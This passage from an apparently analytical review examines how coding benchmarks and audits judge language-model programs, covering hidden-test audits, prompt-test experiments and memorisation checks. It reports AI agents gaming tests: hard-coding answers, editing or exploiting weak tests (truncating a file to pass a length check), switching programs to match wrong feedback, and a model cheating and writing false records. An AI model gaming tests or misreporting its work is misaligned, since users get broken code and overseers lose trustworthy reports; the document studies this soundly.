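| Model | Original tests | With added tests | Passing programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 13% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 18% |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1% | 29.3% | 14% |
| CodeGen 16B | 32.9% | 26.8% | 19% |

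CodeGen was trained only to predict text and code, so rewards cannot explain why its programs failed. Hard-coding is also unlikely to explain most of the failures in the table, because a program that stored only the examples in the description would usually have failed the original tests too. The additional tests lowered scores further when a model had more attempts. The largest relative drop was 28.9 per cent with 100 attempts per task, compared with 19.3 per cent for a single sampled attempt.

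One rejected program, written by ChatGPT, was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted the elements but then put them into a Python set, which does not preserve order. The program passed the original tests because the elements in those tests happened to come out in the right order. Given [6, 8, 1] as both lists, it returns [8, 1, 6].

A small number of well-chosen tests found almost as many errors as the full suite. Liu and colleagues selected about 16 tests per task, partly by choosing ones that had caught wrong programs from other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0 per cent on this reduced suite, compared with 76.2 per cent on the full one. When they instead chose about 11 tests per task to exercise every branch of the reference solution, GPT-4 scored 86.0 per cent, so these tests missed many of the errors that the full suite caught. Tests can run every line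 of a program without including an input on which a plausible mistake changes the output.

The audit also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions. One was meant to check whether a date is valid, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject 31 December, an error that none of the original tests caught.

### Audits in 2026

By 2026, models passed the visible tests for most short exercises, but the share of passing programs that failed stronger tests had changed little. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 540 tasks from HumanEval and MBPP. The model was given each task's description and visible tests, and it wrote one program per task in each of two rounds. Only 60 of the 1,080 programs failed the visible tests, compared with about five-sixths of the 2021 model's programs. Of the 1,020 that passed, 110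 (10.8 per cent) failed a larger hidden suite.

Many of those 110 programs may have implemented a reasonable reading of the task. Two AI models, one of which had run the study, classified 68 of them as cases where the description did not determine the expected output. If those classifications were correct, at most 42 of the 1,020 passing programs, or about 4 per cent, clearly contradicted their descriptions. No person checked the classifications, and Dong did this analysis after seeing the main results.

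Larger software tasks have produced higher failure rates. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 solutions that had passed their benchmarks' tests. The solutions came from recent Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini models working as agents. For each solution, an auditing model listed the requirements in the task description, looked for any that the solution might violate, and wrote tests for them. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second model agreed that the description required the tested behaviour. The audit rejected 1,545 solutions, or 34.4 per cent. The rejection rate was 7.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and 43.5 per cent on DeepSWE, which has longer tasks written from scratch.

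These rates depend heavily on the audit procedure. The researchers applied three methods to the same 2,848 passing solutions from DeepSWE:

| Method | Solutions rejected |
|---|---|
| SWE-ABS, which writes tests before seeing any solution | 8.6% |
| A separate audit of every solution | 43.5% |
| A cheaper method that reuses tests from a few audits on all solutions to a task | 64.0% |

Only about half of the solutions that the cheaper method rejected also failed their separate audits. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions. One task required a flag showing whether a text display was "following" its newest entries, but the description did not specify the flag's value when automatic scrolling was off. All 30 audited solutions implemented one sensible interpretation and the reference solution implemented another, so a test based on the reference rejected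 them all.

Correcting a benchmark can turn failures into passes as well as passes into failures. In *CodeAssay* (2026), auditors repaired the descriptions, reference solutions and tests of a set of coding tasks, then graded 1,890 programs again. These repairs turned 83 passes into failures and 87 failures into passes. The overall score would hardly have changed, although 9 per cent of the individual verdicts did.

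### What reading the code adds

The rejected solutions that Yao and colleagues describe in detail failed for different reasons. One was for Navidrome, a music server that needed to store the locations of album artwork. The agent wrote code to find the images but never created the database column for their locations. The benchmark tested only the image search. The program was incomplete, but it showed no sign of being fitted to particular examples.

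Another task involved moving readers' notes from one book to another in Open Library, a book catalogue. The program had to report how many notes it could not move because of conflicts. The description mentioned an example with one failure, and the official test contained exactly one conflict. The agent's code reported 1 whenever there was a conflict, so it failed an added test with two. The researchers classify this as gaming the test, but they note that the description's wording could have suggested the constant, and they make no claim about the model's intent. A count of complete lookup tables could easily miss a hard-coded constant in an otherwise general program.

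A third solution had to produce a compressed file smaller than an earlier one. If the file was not smaller, the code cut off its end, which made the file unusable but still passed the test, because the test compared only the lengths. The agent had exploited the test without storing any expected output, much like the repair patches that passed by doing less than before.

Language models can do some of this reading, but their success depends on the kind of fault. Dong had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra review the 110 failing programs without seeing the hidden tests. It caught 10.7 per cent of them in a single reading. Over eight readings combined, it caught 30 per cent, but also flagged 16 per cent of the programs that passed the hidden tests.

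Open attempts to game a test are easier to recognise. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents contest problems in a setting where they could hard-code the test answers or edit the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at detecting gaming in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both explicitly gamed the tests, but the setting was designed to make this easy, so the frequency would not carry over to ordinary coding requests.

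On contest problems, the simplest hard-coded program ignores its input and prints the sample output from the description. No published audit appears to count such programs, but AlphaCode's results give an upper limit for one family of models. On average, between 0.39 and 0.76 per cent of the models' programs passed the example tests, depending on model size. That figure includes all the correct programs, so programs that passed by printing the sample output must have been rarer.

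## Experiments that change which tests the model sees

An audit can show that a program fails outside its visible tests, but not whether those tests contributed to the error, because the model might have written the same program without them. To find out, researchers give a model the same task several times, change only the tests in the prompt, and compare the programs. Any consistent difference between the programs then comes from the tests.

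Researchers can remove the tests to see what the model writes by default. They can show the inputs without their outputs to measure how much the model gains from seeing the format of the data, or change the outputs to check whether the model uses them at all.

### One description, two rules

Liang and colleagues gave models the earlier request to remove duplicates from a list and three example lists, including [3, 1, 3, 2]. In the first prompt, the outputs kept the order of first appearance, so this list became [3, 1, 2]. The second prompt used the same lists but put the outputs in ascending order, so it became [1, 2, 3]. Each model wrote one program for each prompt, and the researchers ran both on new lists. Given [4, 2, 4, 1], for example, the first program should return [4, 2, 1] and the second [1, 2, 4].

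The researchers wrote 20 families of tasks like this, each with a rule A and a rule B that both fit the description. In one family, a threshold either includes or excludes values equal to it. In others, a search numbers positions from 0 or 1, and the median of an even-length list is the lower or upper of the two middle values. Each family had six versions with different inputs, which made 120 pairs of prompts. Rules A and B gave different outputs for every visible input, so the examples always showed which rule the user wanted.

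A program counted as following a rule only if it gave the rule's output on 30 new inputs where the rules differ and on up to ten more where they agree. A model counted as switching if each of its two programs followed the rule in its own prompt. As a control, the researchers stated each rule in words to check that the model could implement it. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Follows B with no tests | Follows A with tests for A | Follows B with tests for B | Follows B when stated in words | Switches |
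|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 10.0% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 65.0% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 5.8% | 65.3% | 31.7% | 43.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.8% | 88.1% | 32.5% | 88.6% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 25.0% | 92.5% | 66.9% | 100% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.7% | 95.6% | 70.3% | 100% | 65.8% |

Without tests, the models followed rule A in 70 to 89 per cent of cases, so the high scores for A partly reflect what they would have written anyway. Scores for rule B are stronger evidence of whether a model uses the examples. The two 27B models implemented both rules every time the prompt stated them in words, so a lack of ability can't explain why they failed to switch rules on more than a third of the pairs. A lack of ability does explain some of DeepSeek-Coder's failures.

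Results varied greatly between families. Qwen3.8 always switched in nine families, across every version and all three runs, and never switched in three others. With only 20 families, its true average could plausibly be anywhere from 47.5 to 83.1 per cent.

In the duplicate-removal family, when the outputs preserved the original order, Qwen3.6 wrote a loop that tracked the items already seen. When the outputs were sorted, it wrote `sorted(set(data))`. For one version of the task, Qwen2.5-Coder wrote `list(set(data))` for both prompts, which followed neither rule.

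### Errors that contradict the examples

When the tests were based on rule B, 65.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs still followed rule A on all the new inputs. Such a program would fail all three visible tests unless it stored their answers and used rule A for everything else, and Liang and colleagues describe no program of that kind. Most of the model's errors were therefore the opposite of overfitting, because it kept to a familiar default and ignored the examples.

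Another 13.9 per cent of its programs followed neither rule. This group would include any programs that followed a spurious rule matching the visible tests, as well as programs with ordinary bugs and programs like `list(set(data))`. The study doesn't report how many of these programs passed the visible tests.

The two kinds of error need different remedies. Running the three visible tests would catch a program that followed the default rule, and the user could then ask for another attempt. Those tests would never catch an overfitted program, because it passes all three.

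The models wrote each program in one attempt, and Liang and colleagues turned off the step-by-step reasoning mode in the three newer ones. A model that reasons first could compare a draft with the three outputs and notice the mismatch, so the switching rates may be lower than in ordinary use. All five models were fine-tuned, so the experiment can't show how a base model responds to the same prompts.

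### What the outputs add

Liang and colleagues also used 710 ordinary benchmark tasks to measure how much correct example outputs help. They removed any examples from the task descriptions and wrote four prompts per task: the description alone, the description with up to three example inputs, the description with the same inputs and correct outputs, and the description with the same inputs and wrong outputs of the right type. They scored each program only on inputs that were not in the prompt, so hard-coding the examples could not raise the score. These are the results for 378 MBPP exercises with extended tests.

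| Model | Description only | Inputs only | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 66.3% | 69.0% | 73.7% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.4% | 64.0% | 69.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.2% | 68.6% | 76.1% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 72.2% | 76.2% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 70.9% | 74.5% | 79.5% | 47.4% |

Adding correct outputs to the inputs raised every model's score by 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points. But on HumanEval only Qwen3.8 clearly gained from the outputs, and on a set of recent contest problems no model clearly did.

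Wrong outputs lowered scores most for the two models that switched most often, to more than 23 points below their scores with the description alone. DeepSeek-Coder's score barely changed. A model that relies more on tests presumably gains more from correct ones and loses more from wrong ones, but five models are too few to establish this. The scores also don't show whether the models stored the wrong outputs or tried to fit a rule to them.

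In a third experiment, Liang and colleagues tested whether better examples lead to better programs. For each of 180 tasks, they collected faulty programs, most of which they made by changing one detail of a correct program. They then chose the three tests that caught the most faulty programs (the strong set) and the three that caught the fewest (the weak set). On a separate collection of faulty programs, the strong sets caught 92.3 per cent and the weak sets caught 62.0 per cent.

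Models given the strong test sets wrote about as many correct programs as models given the weak ones. The differences ranged from −0.6 to +1.1 points, though given the uncertainty, the benefit could be as large as 5 points. If the models had mainly been fitting programs to the examples, stronger tests should have helped more, because fewer wrong programs pass them. This suggests that the models relied mostly on the description. However, only four of the 1,236 faulty programs in the separate collection came from a model, so the strong tests may be worse at catching the mistakes that models make.

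### Showing a model the tests that will grade it

*Artificial or Just Artful?* reports an experiment with 148 difficult tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of practical Python exercises. Each task has about six tests. Five models received each task with no tests, about half of them, or all of them. Two further prompts included half or all of the tests but prohibited the model from using them to write its code. With every prompt, a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded.

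| Model | No tests | All tests | All tests, use forbidden | Half the tests | Half the tests, use forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 24.3% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Phi-4 | 23.6% | 54.7% | 56.8% | 42.6% | 39.9% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 17.6% | 37.8% | 38.5% | 29.7% | 31.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 15.5% | 37.2% | 37.8% | 29.1% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4% | 49.2% | 52.4% | 39.5% | 37.8% |

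Showing all the tests roughly doubled every model's success rate, and telling the models not to use them made almost no difference. That instruction did change the code some models wrote. Ministral's code differed from the version it wrote without seeing the tests by about 41 added or deleted lines when it was allowed to use them, and by 18 when it was not. Many of the extra lines were presumably comments, because the number of non-comment lines grew much less. Phi-4 showed a similar pattern, but both models passed the tests just as often when they were told not to use them.

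The researchers also read the code for more than 30 tasks on which the prompts had produced very different programs. They found four patterns:

- **Refinement:** The model changed its program to match behaviour that the tests required. This was the most common pattern.
- **Test hard coding:** Pieces of test code leaked into the program.
- **Quick and dirty programming:** The program passed but was less well organised. For one task, Phi-4 wrote four helper functions without tests and at most one with them.
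- **No adaptation:** The program stayed essentially the same, usually because the task was easy, such as simulating dice rolls.

Because the researchers picked tasks with large differences, these patterns can't show how common each one is across all 148 tasks.

One case of test code in a solution came from OpenCoder, which was asked to read data about countries and raise an error if the data was missing. The model wrote a correct program when it saw half the tests, but when it saw all of them, it wrote a line that replaced missing data with an empty collection, so the error never occurred. One of the additional tests contained an empty collection like this, and the researchers conclude that the model had copied it. That is plausible, but the substitution is also very common in Python. Either way, the program failed a test that the model had seen, so it was not overfitted to the visible tests.

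### Whether the gain is overfitting

The same tests were used in the prompt and for scoring, so a perfect solution and a lookup table would both have passed. The higher success rates are therefore not evidence of overfitting. The study also acknowledges that BigCodeBench's tests are often more precise than its descriptions. Even an excellent programmer who hadn't seen the tests would probably miss a requirement that appears only in them.

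This problem affects other experiments that add tests to a prompt. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, point out that an improvement may come simply from a more informative specification. In an example from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents handled a series of requests for the same software. Seeing the tests from earlier requests helped the agents avoid breaking existing features, but also revealed names and conventions that the next request assumed.

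The prompts with half the tests provide better evidence, because the other half was held out. With these prompts, each model improved by 60 to 64 per cent as much as it did with all the tests. As in Austin and colleagues' experiment with one visible assertion, hard-coding can't explain most of this improvement. The remaining gap could come from overfitting to the visible half or from requirements that appeared only in the hidden half.

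One of the programs that the study classifies as refinement does look overfitted. The description specified a program that reads data from "a given URL or local file". Without tests, every model wrote code that expected an ordinary path such as `/home/user/data`. The tests used `file://` addresses, and the models given those tests wrote code that accepted local files only in that form. This code matches the tests but rejects ordinary paths, which the description seems to allow. The score doesn't reflect this fault because no test uses an ordinary path.

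*Artificial or Just Artful?* attributes the models' use of forbidden tests to pretraining on text, which rewards a model for using any clue in its context. It argues that later training and instructions only partly restrain this behavior. But it doesn't compare a base model with a fine-tuned version of the same model, so it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Austin and colleagues' base model also solved more exercises when its prompt contained assertions, but it had no instruction to ignore them.

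### Hiding the test from a model that is repairing its code

If a model overfits by reading a test's expected outputs, hiding the test should make overfitting harder. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, tried this on 449 real issues in Python projects. Issues rarely come with tests, so one tool wrote a patch for each issue and another wrote a test from the issue's description. If the patch failed the test, a language model revised the patch or the test, up to 15 times. The researchers then ran the projects' own hidden tests on the patches.

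With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the original patches passed the generated test, and 50 of these (21.8 per cent) failed the hidden tests. Ahmed and colleagues call this percentage the overfitting rate. But the tool wrote the patches without access to the generated test, so they could not have overfitted to it. The 50 that failed are false positives of a weak or mistaken test.

The revised patches are a better place to look for overfitting. The researchers compared three amounts of information.

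| What the model saw while revising | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: patches that passed the generated test | Of these, failed hidden tests | GPT-4o: patches that passed the generated test | Of these, failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test and extra information about the fault | 22 | 14 (64%) | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Pass or fail, and the extra information | 18 | 13 (72%) | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Pass or fail only | 14 | 8 (57%) | 16 | 11 (69%) |

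Hiding the test did not clearly reduce the share of wrong patches, though there were too few patches to detect a modest change. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model can still fit its patch to the test when it is told only that the patch failed. Selection may be just as important, because the model revised only patches that had failed the test at first, and those issues were probably harder and had more mistaken tests. Retrying until a patch passes would then let more wrong patches through, even if the model did not fit them to the test.

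In one of their examples, a website showed stored data in Python's notation instead of JSON. The generated test checked only one valid value. The revised patch converted valid values correctly but showed an empty placeholder for values that can't be written as JSON, where the hidden test required the original text. It is doubtful that the visible test caused this error, because a programmer who had only read the issue might also have guessed wrong about invalid values.

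When the researchers gave the models the project's real tests for the issue, 5.8 per cent of Claude's patches that passed those tests and 11.3 per cent of GPT-4o's still failed. These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones, because these patches could fail only by breaking older features.

As in Zhang and Park's table tasks, feedback from visible tests can't repair a program that already passes them. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) divided functional and security tests into visible and hidden groups. Between 5.6 and 18.8 per cent of the programs that passed all the visible tests failed the hidden ones. In one set of 55 cases, every first attempt by DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed the visible tests, so the repair procedure changed nothing, but five of the programs failed the hidden tests.

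### When a visible test is wrong

When a visible test is wrong, a model has to choose between following the problem description and matching the example. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*COBALT*, 2026) created such tests for 184 programming problems by swapping the outputs of two visible tests that had different outputs. They left any other visible tests correct. The model wrote a program, saw one visible test that the program failed, and revised the program, up to eight times. Correct hidden tests determined the score, so a model whose first program was correct could keep its score by not changing it. The models could not edit the tests, whereas in the benchmark ImpossibleBench they can.

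| Model | First program correct | After one revision | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2% | 25.5% | 25.0% |

All four models did worse after revising their programs. Claude's score kept improving when the tests were correct, so the swapped tests must have caused its decline. GPT-5's score rose from 71.4 per cent to 79.7, fell to 73.4, then rose to 79.5. Chen and colleagues found that it reacted to whichever test it had just seen, changing a correct program to pass a swapped test and changing it back when a correct test then failed.

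Chen and colleagues also counted revisions that made a program pass the swapped test it had just failed, along with all the correct visible tests. These revisions occurred in 294 of GPT-5's 2,944 attempts and 297 of Claude's, about one in ten for each model. They sorted the revisions into three types: hard coding; "logic overfitting", where the program adds a faulty general rule but still addresses the original problem; and "semantic drifting", where it solves a different problem. They used GPT-5 to label the revisions, and its labels matched their own on 47 of 50.

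In a task to recognise prime numbers, one swapped test required True for 0. The program already rejected 2, apparently because of the other swapped test. The model added a special case that returned True for 0 and explained in a comment that it was following the feedback. The resulting program was wrong only for 0 and 2, so random held-out tests would almost never have revealed the errors.

Another task asked for the lowest price a shopper must pay if he can steal items while the cashier is busy. A swapped test required 0 for a case where the cashier was never busy and the correct answer was 111. The revised program let the shopper take everything without paying, so it printed 0 for every input. Chen and colleagues class this as semantic drifting, which was the most common kind for most of the models. Hard coding was relatively uncommon.

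Some of the counted revisions did no harm. One problem required the input to contain each number from 1 to N exactly once, but a test input contained 2 twice. To match the swapped output, the model revised its program to lower all the numbers so that the smallest became 1. The smallest number in any valid input is already 1, so the change had no effect on valid inputs.

Chen and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with rewards for passing correct tests and repeated the training with some swapped tests in the feedback.

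| Model | Hard coding | Logic overfitting | Semantic drifting | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 9 | 26 | 25 | 1 | 61 |
| After reward training | 40 | 70 | 82 | 4 | 196 |
| With swapped tests in training | 23 | 45 | 45 | 6 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73 | 67 | 89 | 0 | 229 |
| After reward training | 435 | 171 | 249 | 0 | 855 |
| With swapped tests in training | 15 | 6 | 64 | 0 | 85 |

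Reward training more than tripled the totals. Part of the increase could come from the models' greater ability after training, because a revision counted only if the program also passed the correct visible tests. But R1-Distill's first programs were correct only about a third more often after training, so ability probably can't explain the whole increase. The feedback during training was always correct, and the models had learned to rely on it. Once the training included wrong feedback, Qwen3's total fell below its starting level. Its score on the altered problems was 50.5 per cent after eight revisions, compared with 47.7 per cent for its first programs.

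Both smaller models had already been trained to reason, so their original totals don't show how a base model treats a wrong test. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also no longer the strongest models. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a related problem, taking over work from a weaker model that has cheated on tests or written a false record. Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the work they took over was sound, and 81 per cent when the weaker model had cheated. On the sessions with cheating, Gemini 4 Argon scored 98 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64 per cent, so even strong models differ widely in how reliably they find and repair such work.

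## Tests for recalled solutions to published problems

Changing the visible tests can't expose every kind of wrong program. A recalled solution can be general and correct for the published problem but wrong for a user who asked for something slightly different.

One MBPP exercise asks for the nth decagonal number, which counts the dots in a pattern of nested ten-sided figures. The formula is 4n² − 3n, so the third decagonal number is 27. For twelve-sided figures, the formula is 5n² − 4n and the third number is 33. A model that gives 4n² − 3n when asked for the twelve-sided version has solved the published exercise instead of the one requested. Both formulas give 1 when n is 1, so a visible example with that input would not reveal the mistake.

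Most reuse of known code is harmless. Correct programs often share standard algorithms and library calls, and a programmer who needs to test for primes should use a textbook method. In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore count recall as harmful only when a model fails to adapt to a changed task and still writes code that resembles the old solution.

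Recalling published solutions makes a model score higher on unchanged benchmark tasks than it would on new problems. Researchers test for recall by searching training data, comparing scores on old and new problems, altering known tasks, and asking models for details that the prompt does not contain.

### Searching the training data

If a model's training data is public, researchers can check whether it contains a benchmark's solutions. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched parts of two public collections, the Pile and the Stack, for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP. They compared each solution with every stretch of code of the same length and kept the 500 closest matches. A plagiarism detector then compared the structure of those matches with the solution's, ignoring variable names.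 A solution counted as seen if either comparison gave a perfect score.

| Benchmark | Solutions found in the Pile | Solutions found in the Stack |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 12.2% | 18.9% |
| MBPP | 3.6% | 20.8% |

These figures could be too low, because the search covered only one solution per task and only part of each collection. They also include some false matches. For example, the reference solution to one exercise counts the numbers in a list that are at least zero, but the detector gave a perfect score to a function that counts those that are at most zero, because the two have the same structure.

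Contamination estimates for the same benchmark vary widely with the data and the definition of a match. *MHPP* (2024) reports that a detection tool flagged 65.4 per cent of MBPP's test exercises, compared with 3.3 per cent in Austin and colleagues' overlap check. *MHPP* suggests that some exercises came from websites, since their writers could consult the internet.

Finding a solution in the training data does not show that it helped the model. StarCoderBase, a code model trained on the Stack, solved 71.2 per cent of the 104 MBPP exercises whose solutions were in the Stack and 33.8 per cent of the rest. The 104 might have been easier, so Riddell and colleagues tested this with CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile, where only two of the 104 solutions appeared. It solved 11.5 per cent of the 104, compared with 19.6 per cent of all the exercises. The 104 were therefore not easier for CodeGen-NL,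 which is good evidence that exposure helped StarCoderBase. The same check doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions in the Pile were also in the Stack.

A model may fail to recall a solution even when its training data contains many similar programs. One exercise asks for the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on. The Stack, on which StarCoderBase was trained, contained at least ten programs similar to the solution, but the model wrote a program that added up all the whole numbers below n. That sum is a more familiar exercise, so the model may have recalled the wrong program.

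Removing the solutions found in the Stack lowered StarCoderBase's HumanEval score from 30.5 to 22.6 per cent. The ranking of the three models in the study stayed the same, but *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) found that rankings differed between leaked and unleaked benchmarks. All these models are now several generations old.

### Comparing a program with the published code

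Companies rarely publish the training data of their leading models, but researchers can compare the models' output with the public solution. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had Claude models build 186 existing open-source projects from specifications. It split each generated program into overlapping runs of 12 tokens (words, symbols or parts of words) and measured the share of runs that also appeared in the original project.

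| Model | Tasks with more than 50% overlap | Tasks with more than 75% overlap | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 | 13 | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 10 | 97.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 8 | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 1 | 91.9% |

Two programs written to the same specification must share some code. But Sonnet 5 had the same specifications and exceeded 50 per cent overlap on only two tasks, so the specifications alone can't explain the overlap in the other models' programs. Fable 5 probably reproduced large parts of the original code in about one task in six. These programs may still be correct, because each specification describes the published project.

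Other kinds of task show less copying. *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes refactoring tasks, each based on a real change to a public project. The agents' passing solutions were much less similar to the original changes than copied code would be. Such comparisons can rule out word-for-word copying, but not the possibility that the model recalled the idea and wrote different code to implement it.

### Comparing problems by date

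A model can't have memorised a problem first published after its training data ended, so an evaluator can compare the model's scores on problems from before and after that cutoff. LiveCodeBench, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes this comparison possible because its creators keep adding new interview questions.

A lower score on newer problems may also mean that the newer problems are harder. Comparing several models helps separate difficulty from recall. Harder problems should lower every model's score from the same date, whereas recall should make each model's score fall at its own training cutoff. A new problem can also closely resemble an old one, so a late publication date does not guarantee that the solution was absent from a model's training data.

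*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8 per cent of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, but only 17.3 per cent of 110 issues created after the model's release. The two sets cover different projects and may differ greatly in difficulty, so this date comparison does not show how much of the gap of almost 30 points is due to recall.

### Altering a known task

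Changing a published task avoids the need for new problems. Zhang and colleagues did this for the 378 exercises in MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, and the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench:

1. GPT-5 changed one piece of logic in the reference solution and kept the function's inputs the same.
2. It rewrote the description to match the new solution, with as few changes of wording as possible.
3. GPT-5 and four human programmers checked that the description matched the solution and that the new task was about as difficult as the old one.
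4. The researchers confirmed that the new solution passed a new set of tests.

One modified task was to return a number's binary digits in reverse, so that 8 gives "0001" instead of "1000". Another was to find the k smallest numbers in a list instead of the k largest.

The researchers then calculated a memorisation index for each model:

index = similarity × relative loss of accuracy

Similarity measures how closely the model's answers to the altered tasks resemble the old reference solutions, from 0 to 1. It is the average of a score for code structure and a score for text. The relative loss is the drop in accuracy from the original tasks to the altered ones, divided by the accuracy on the originals, or 0 if the model did better on the altered tasks. The index is the product of similarity and relative loss, so it stays low when a model reuses old code successfully or fails with code unlike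 the old solution.

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, solved 59 of 228 BigCodeBench tasks in their original form and 37 after the changes, according to the published percentages. Its relative loss was 1 − 37/59 = 0.373. Its average similarity was 0.192, so its index was 0.192 × 0.373 = 0.072.

### Model size and the index

The table gives the index for two families of Qwen 2.5 models. The researchers left the smallest general model out of the BigCodeBench results because it solved too few of the original tasks for a meaningful comparison.

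| Parameters | General models, MBPP+ | Code models, MBPP+ | General models, BigCodeBench | Code models, BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.072 | 0.062 | – | 0.178 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.144 | 0.163 |
| 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.033 | 0.140 | 0.163 |
| 7 billion | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.130 | 0.148 |
| 14 billion | 0.011 | 0.031 | 0.084 | 0.124 |
| 32 billion | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.114 | 0.118 |

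Larger models generally had a lower index, although their code often resembled the old solutions just as closely. The largest general model scored 77.3 per cent on the altered MBPP+ exercises, slightly above its 75.1 per cent on the originals, but its BigCodeBench score fell from 44.0 to 27.0 per cent after the problems were altered. Several earlier studies had found more memorisation in larger models, but a measure based only on similarity would count successful reuse as memorisation.

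On MBPP+, the index was usually highest when the researchers changed a condition or limit, or added a step that transforms the data first. It was lower when they replaced one function with another.

A correct answer to an altered task may also resemble the old solution, which makes the index less reliable. For example, the programs for the k largest and the k smallest numbers can differ by a single word. A model could get a high index even if only its correct answers resembled the old solutions. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculated a version that counts similarity only on tasks where the model solved the original and failed the altered task. Even then, a failed program may be a reasonable attempt at the new task with an ordinary bug. Running the failed program on the original task's tests would be a more direct check, since a recalled solution should pass them.

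### Other reasons for a lower score

Added difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the models' drop in performance on the altered tasks. Human programmers who did not know the models' results judged the original and altered tasks equally difficult in 91 per cent of the MBPP+ pairs and 79 per cent of the BigCodeBench pairs. In the remaining pairs, they judged the altered task easier about as often as harder.

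An altered task's new description may also be less clear than the original. As a control, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 reword the original descriptions without changing the tasks. Rewording alone had little effect. The general Qwen models' average relative loss was zero on MBPP+, compared with 0.118 for the altered tasks, and 0.054 on BigCodeBench, compared with 0.459.

This control used the original tests, so it can't detect problems with the new ones. For MBPP+ the researchers kept the old test inputs and calculated new outputs, but for BigCodeBench they had to write new tests. If those tests check behavior the descriptions don't specify more often than the original ones do, part of the loss on BigCodeBench is not due to recall.

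The altered task may also be less common than the original. For example, many programs convert numbers to binary, but few return the digits in reverse. A model may do worse on a rare task because its training data included fewer similar ones, even if it isn't recalling the familiar solution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled this out. One test would be to make the same kinds of changes to problems published after the model's training cutoff. If the rarity of the altered tasks is the cause, accuracy should fall about as much on these problems as on the older ones.

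### Disguising a familiar project

Chen and colleagues used newer problems in this way, but they disguised the tasks without changing what the program should do. They reworded each SWE-bench issue, renamed the project's files, functions and classes (`QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`, for example), reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the fault. The fault and the tests stayed the same, and software translated the agent's changes back into the original project for grading.

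| Model | Solved in the original project | Solved in the disguised project |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini attempted only the 300 issues that had shown the strongest signs of leakage, so its scores are not comparable with the others. When the researchers tested the other three models on each change separately, renaming lowered scores the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue lowered only DeepSeek's score, by 2 points.

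Code with unfamiliar names may be harder for anyone to understand. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised the 110 issues created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.3 per cent) both with and without the disguise, but a loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five issues. The contrast is clearer in the number of steps the agent took, which the disguise increased by 76 per cent on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8 per cent on the newer issues.

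The agents therefore benefited from knowing the older projects, but they may not have remembered the fixes. On one issue in Django, a popular web framework, an agent took 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same fix both times. With the original names, it quickly found the right file. An experienced Django programmer would have the same advantage, and most users would welcome it in an agent.

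### Asking for details that the prompt omits

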